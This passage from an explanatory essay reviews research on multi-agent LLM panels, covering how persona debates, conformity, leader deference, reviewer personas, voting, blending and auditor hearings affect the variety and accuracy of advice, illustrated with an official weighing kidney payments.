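The retraining experiment is the best evidence for the argument, because the roles stayed the same while their answers changed with the model. The shared bias in assigning blame and the sensitivity to framing support it less directly. The evidence for the argument conflicts less with the evidence for the reply than it appears to, since the reply is strongest where the prompt names the point in dispute and the argument is strongest where it doesn't. For example, a prompt that describes a worker who thinks the ban on payment wrongs her will probably produce that view, but if the prompt says only that she is low-paid, whether she thinks so depends on the model.

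Separately trained models share some of these defaults but not all of them. They differed widely in omission bias, so a mixed panel would be more likely to split when the official's wording had made inaction attractive. Three of the four models tended to blame the storyteller, but Qwen3 did not. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), mixing different kinds of agents made groups less likely to settle on a biased answer. But all three frontier models reassured people by default, and a mix of ten models came only about a point closer to human moral judgments than the best single model did. For those defaults, the official would gain more from adding the missing values and the unwelcome position to one model's prompt than from adding models from four more companies.

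## Debate between roles and the final summary

So far the official's advisers have mostly answered separately. She could instead have the five roles read one another's advice on kidney payments and argue about it. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each role gives a first answer.
2. Each role reads what the others wrote.
3. Each role keeps or revises its answer. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat.
4. A vote, a judge or a summary turns the answers into one result.

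In a debate, the economist might catch the surgeon's mistake, or the low-paid worker might raise a point the Kantian has to answer. Yao found that group discussion brought out many opinions that follow-up questions to each persona did not. But a debate can also lose a minority view at any step.

### First answers

If the roles answer in turn, each role after the first sees the earlier answers, so those answers influence the later ones even in the opening round. The official can prevent this by having each role write its opening answer before it sees the others.

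In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested such a blind start with groups of AI agents that wrote research proposals on 20 topics from a machine-learning conference. Usually, every agent in a group ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains. A set of 50 proposals can score from 1, if all are identical, to 50, if they have nothing in common.

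Groups that started blind had more varied ideas in the first round, but the advantage did not reliably last. With personas of senior researchers, the final proposals scored 2.67 after a blind start and 3.13 when members spoke in turn and always saw the whole conversation. With personas of first-year doctoral students, the scores were 2.20 and 2.24. The official should therefore save the first answers before the debate begins.

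These scores compare the final proposals of 50 separate sessions on one topic. A low score means running the group again produces much the same proposal. The scores don't measure how much the members disagreed during a session.

### Revision and conformity

Suppose an adviser's first answer is right with probability p. Debate talks it out of a right answer with probability d and out of a wrong one with probability r. Its accuracy afterwards is

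p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r,

which is an improvement only if r/d > p/(1 − p). An adviser that starts at 70% must be more than 2.3 times as easy to correct as to mislead. If both probabilities are 20%, debate lowers its accuracy to 62%, because it has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, review earlier experiments showing that models tend to conform to answers they see, small models most of all, and sometimes abandon a correct answer for a wrong consensus. When researchers separated the effects of discussion and voting, a majority vote on the first answers accounted for most of the gain that others had credited to debate. In another comparison, debate did no better than self-consistency with the same number of responses. In one workshop study, debate was 1.3 percentage points ahead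 for the same computing time, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Conformity also hides how close the vote was, and a narrow majority deserves less trust than a unanimous one. If five independent advisers each start out right 70% of the time and the minority always gives in, every debate ends 5–0, but the final answer is right only 84% of the time. Unless the official kept the advisers' answers from before the debate, she can't tell which majorities were narrow.

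### Deference to a leader

Chen and colleagues also varied who was in the group and how its members related to one another. They compared five structures:

- Naive: researchers with no distinct roles.
- Leader-led: a senior expert who directs two collaborators.
- Horizontal: first-year doctoral students working as equals.
- Interdisciplinary: senior experts from different fields.
- Vertical: a mixture of senior, mid-career and junior researchers.

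With the proposals from all 20 topics pooled, the horizontal groups had the highest Vendi score, at 8.08, and the interdisciplinary groups the lowest, at 4.65.

In the leader-led groups, the collaborators mostly stayed within the leader's plan. They opened a turn with a phrase such as "Building on" or "Excellent point" in about 61% of sessions, and with a sign of disagreement in fewer than 1%. In one session on neuroscience, the leader told one collaborator to explore brain imaging and the other to consider its limits and ethics. Neither suggested a different direction, and the final proposal was about brain imaging. The collaborators' turns were also closer in meaning to the leader's opening than the students' turns were to their first speaker's, which suggests that phrases such as "Building on" were not just politeness. The collaborators together wrote only about 340 words per session,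 compared with 1,200 for the students, so the shorter discussion may explain some of the lost variety.

When all members spoke as equals, Chen and colleagues found slightly more variety among senior researchers than among junior ones. They conclude that expertise reduces diversity when it comes with a hierarchy.

That explanation fits the interdisciplinary groups less well because they had no appointed leader. They are also the closest match to the official's panel of professions. Their proposals repeated one formula, often a "multi-scale" model linking several fields. Their 924 titles used only 729 different words, while the students' 632 titles used 958. Experts who have to combine their fields may keep arriving at the same combination. DeepSeek-V3 scored the expert groups higher for quality, 8.50 out of 10 against the students' 7.88, but it was scoring its own proposals, and it rated the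 students' ideas more workable.

The full ranking of the five structures is uncertain. Leader-led groups came second when Chen and colleagues pooled the topics, but they scored well below the student groups when the score measured variety within each topic. The appendices also imply two different within-topic scores for naive groups, about 1.7 and 3.1. The interdisciplinary groups scored below the student groups on both measures.

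### When each speaker is a different model

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the three members of each group. The table gives the average Vendi score within a topic.

| Structure | One model, 20 topics | Three models, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Leader-led | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Horizontal | 2.76 | 2.64 |

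Mixing models raised variety by 34% in the interdisciplinary groups. The 15% rise in the leader-led groups and the small fall in the horizontal groups could both be due to chance. The paper's main text describes the ranking of structures as robust to mixing, but in the appendix the interdisciplinary groups moved from last place to first. The differences among the three mixed groups could also be due to chance.

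The comparison probably understates the benefit of mixing, because Chen and colleagues ran 25 sessions per topic with mixed models and 50 with one model, and larger samples tend to have higher Vendi scores. When they ran mixed horizontal groups on all 20 topics with 50 sessions each, the score was 3.40 and exceeded the single-model score on 19 topics. This result contradicts their conclusion that horizontal groups gain nothing from mixing.

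Mixing models therefore seems to have prevented much of the collapse, at least between sessions. An official has more reason to use separate models for a debate among experts than for a set of separate answers. In the creative tasks described earlier, where the answers were separate, personas supplied more of the variety.

### Reviewers instead of debaters

A panel of agents can criticise an answer without debating it. *MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure modelled on academic peer review. One agent writes an answer, and several reviewers accept or reject it without seeing one another's comments. A meta-reviewer weighs the reviews and decides whether the first agent must revise. With the same number of agents, this procedure was about as accurate as debate and used roughly half as many tokens.

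Wang and colleagues then gave the reviewers personas, such as a conservative reviewer and an aggressive one. Accuracy fell in all five models they tested, by 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 0.7 to 3.0 points on school mathematics. On MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose in three models, fell in one and stayed the same in the other. Each score came from three runs of 100 questions, so most of these changes could individually be chance, but it is harder to attribute all ten falls on the first two tests to chance.

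The proposed explanation is that aggressive reviewers found fault with correct answers, which confused the meta-reviewer and led to unnecessary revisions. In the formula above, the personas raised d. They added little variety because the reviewers' comments already varied between random draws. An official who tells one adviser to attack every draft should expect it to criticize good drafts as well.

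### Roles that divide the work

Personas may be more useful when group members have to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 play a game in which each copy chose a number and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The copies could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" in the same way, the next total is likely to be too low, and the total swings back and forth.

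Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a persona for every copy, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other copies might do. Personas made the copies differ consistently, so some regularly contributed more to the total than others. The copies' choices fit together to serve the shared goal only in the third condition.

The groups did not succeed significantly more often in any condition. The result shows that personas can help copies settle into different roles, but not that this improves the group's performance. The official could use personas to divide the work, giving the surgeon the section on donor health and the economist the section on unpaid donors, without expecting the two to judge payment independently.

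### Which personas win moral arguments

*Synthetic Socratic Debates*, the study of how personas assign blame in personal conflicts, also had personas with opposing verdicts argue. Political ideology and personality affected the outcomes most. Liberal personas and those with open personalities won and reached agreement more often. As the debates went on, the models became more confident and appealed less to emotion or to the speaker's credibility.

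Human judges had split evenly on these cases, so a persona that keeps winning does not necessarily have the better argument. The model may find some positions easier to defend or harder to resist. In the political debates described earlier, characters drifted towards the model's default opinion, and something similar could happen here. If the utilitarian wins the official's debate about kidney payments, the official could have a different model play the same roles. A different winner would suggest that the first result depended partly on the model. She can infer little from the rise in confidence, since it occurred in cases with no agreed answer.

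### A vote, a pick or a blend

The final step can lose whatever variety remains after the debate. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared three ways of producing a final answer, without any debate beforehand. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, including coding, science and ethical questions such as organ allocation. Then either a panel of three other models chose an answer, the three models that had answered voted, or Claude Sonnet wrote a blended answer. The table shows how often judges preferred the result to one ordinary answer from Claude Opus, counting ties as half.

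| Answers and final step | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, panel picks one | 81% | 61% |
| Three models vote | 50% | 51% |
| Three models, one blended answer | 18% | 31% |
| Three copies of Opus, panel picks one | 51% | 50% |

The original judges had also done the picking, which inflated the first figure. The effects shrank with independent judges but kept their direction.

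Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let M be the average quality of the answers, O the expected quality of the best one, and s the skill of whoever selects, where 0 is a random choice and 1 a perfect one. The expected result is

Q = sO + (1 − s)M.

If repeated answers from the best single model have quality μ, a mixed team does better only when s exceeds (μ − M)/(O − M). For example, if the mixed team's answers average 6 out of 10 (M), the best of them averages 9 (O), and the best model alone averages 7.5 (μ), the selector has to be more than halfway between random and perfect. A summary that blends the answers doesn't select among them, so its quality stays near the average, or falls below it if the parts don't fit together.

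This could help explain why the earlier studies of combined answers reached different conclusions about mixing models, since both relied on blending. But blended answers often beat single ones in those studies, so blending isn't always as harmful as it was here. The judges also compared complete answers, and a blended memo might lose overall but still mention more considerations. The experiment used no personas, so it can't show whether giving the three copies of Opus different roles would have given the panel more to choose from.

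The official's summariser will often be the same model that played the speakers. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, a leader with the same weights wrote the conclusion from only the latest rounds, at a lower temperature, so an objection that disappeared early would never reach it. A summariser with the same weights that rates the low-paid worker's argument as weak may also leave it out for the same reason the other roles ignored it. Changing the summariser may not be enough, because in the blending experiment it was a different model from the speakers and still did badly. The official can compare the summary with the first answers to see what is missing.

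### A hearing with an auditor

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a more formal procedure for checking facts. They took 300 real claims and gave every system the same passages for each, which combined evidence collected by human fact-checkers with irrelevant material. A single judge read the passages and decided whether the claim was supported, refuted, disputed or impossible to settle. The alternative was a hearing:

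1. An advocate and a challenger separately quote passages that bear on the claim.
2. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are genuine.
3. An auditor decides what each quotation shows, without knowing who proposed it or for which side.
4. The software derives a verdict from the findings that the auditor confirmed, or the hearing abstains.

One small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, filled every role in the main comparison.

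| Procedure | Right out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five judges | 196 | 18,678 |
| Hearing alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge, corrected by the hearing | 195 | about 21,000 |

The hearing alone did badly because it abstained on 132 claims. The last row uses the hearing's verdict when it reached one and the judge's verdict otherwise. This combination corrected 16 of the judge's mistakes and introduced seven new ones. It gained 3.0 percentage points over one judge (interval 0 to 6.0), while the vote gained 3.3 points (interval 0.3 to 6.7). An elaborate set of roles therefore did about as well, at a similar cost, as asking the same question five times with the passages in a different order. The hearing does leave a record of quotations that the official could inspect.

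The auditor's model largely determined the outcome. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85 to 95% of claims, regardless of which models proposed the quotations. Hearings with the same proposers but Qwen auditors of different sizes ended the same way on 72 to 75%.

Using an auditor from another company did not make the hearing more independent. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how far the hearing's errors coincided with those of a 27B Qwen judge, on a scale where 0 is what accuracy alone would predict and 1 is complete overlap. The overlap was 0.43 with a Qwen auditor of the same size and 0.54 with Google's Gemma 4 31B, a difference that could be due to chance. As judges, the 27B Qwen model and Gemma had an overlap of 0.78, compared with only 0.52 between the 27B Qwen and a smaller Qwen model. Both larger models were less likely to reach a decision than the smaller one. An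 official who needs an independent auditor would do better to compare models' answers on known cases than to rely on the company's name.

Copies of the same model can approve one another's mistakes. In another test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The small model's advocate and challenger both quoted it as refuting the claim, and its auditor agreed. The software accepted the verdict because the quotation was genuine. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

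These were small or medium-sized models with reasoning switched off, and the larger ones might have done better with prompts designed for them.

### Several voices in one model's reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may already simulate a debate in its reasoning, as Junsol Kim and colleagues argued in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (January 2026). They compared the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with that of ordinary instruction-trained models. The reasoning models more often wrote questions and answered them, switched perspective and reconciled conflicting views. They also showed more varied internal activity associated with different personalities and kinds of expertise.

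Some evidence suggests that conversational behaviour helps the models reason. Strengthening an internal feature linked to conversational surprise roughly doubled a smaller reasoning model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle. Rewarding a model only for correct answers also increased its conversational behaviour, without any instruction to produce it.

A staged debate may add less to a reasoning model than to one that answers at once, because a reasoning model's output already includes objections to its first idea. But the evidence about these objections comes mainly from problems with correct answers, where an objection can expose a wrong step. It doesn't show that they add moral outlooks the model would otherwise leave out. The objections also come from the same weights as the first idea, so both can contain the same mistake.

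### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on people gives a reason to doubt assigned dissent. In experiments published in 2001, some of them reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who were assigned to argue against the majority. In one comparison, some listeners knew that the devil's advocate agreed with her assigned position, some knew that she disagreed with it, and some did not know her opinion.

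Sincere dissent stimulated people's thinking more than any of the three kinds of devil's advocate did, and it led to more and better solutions. Even a devil's advocate who believed what she argued was less effective, so being assigned the role seems to matter. People may not feel they have to answer someone who is playing a part.

All dissent on a role panel is assigned, but the comparison with people holds only in part. The other roles needn't be told about the assignment, so the worker's objection can reach the economist as an ordinary message, with nothing to mark it as an exercise. It also isn't clear that a model would respond to sincerity as people do. An experimenter could test whether it does by telling only some groups that the objector was following instructions.

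The finding applies more directly to the official, because she wrote the instructions herself. If she told a persona to oppose payment, she may discount its objection even when the argument is good. She would be right to ignore the fact that it objected, since it would have objected whatever the merits. The aggressive reviewers in Wang and colleagues' experiment had the same defect. A sincere dissenter's refusal to concede to four colleagues is some evidence that they failed to answer her arguments, but a persona's refusal is not evidence of this if it was told never to concede.

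A separately trained model that opposes payment without being told to comes closer to sincere dissent, because its disagreement comes from its own training. Its objection may still be wrong. The model may also drop the objection after reading the others' answers, so the official should ask for its view before the debate starts.
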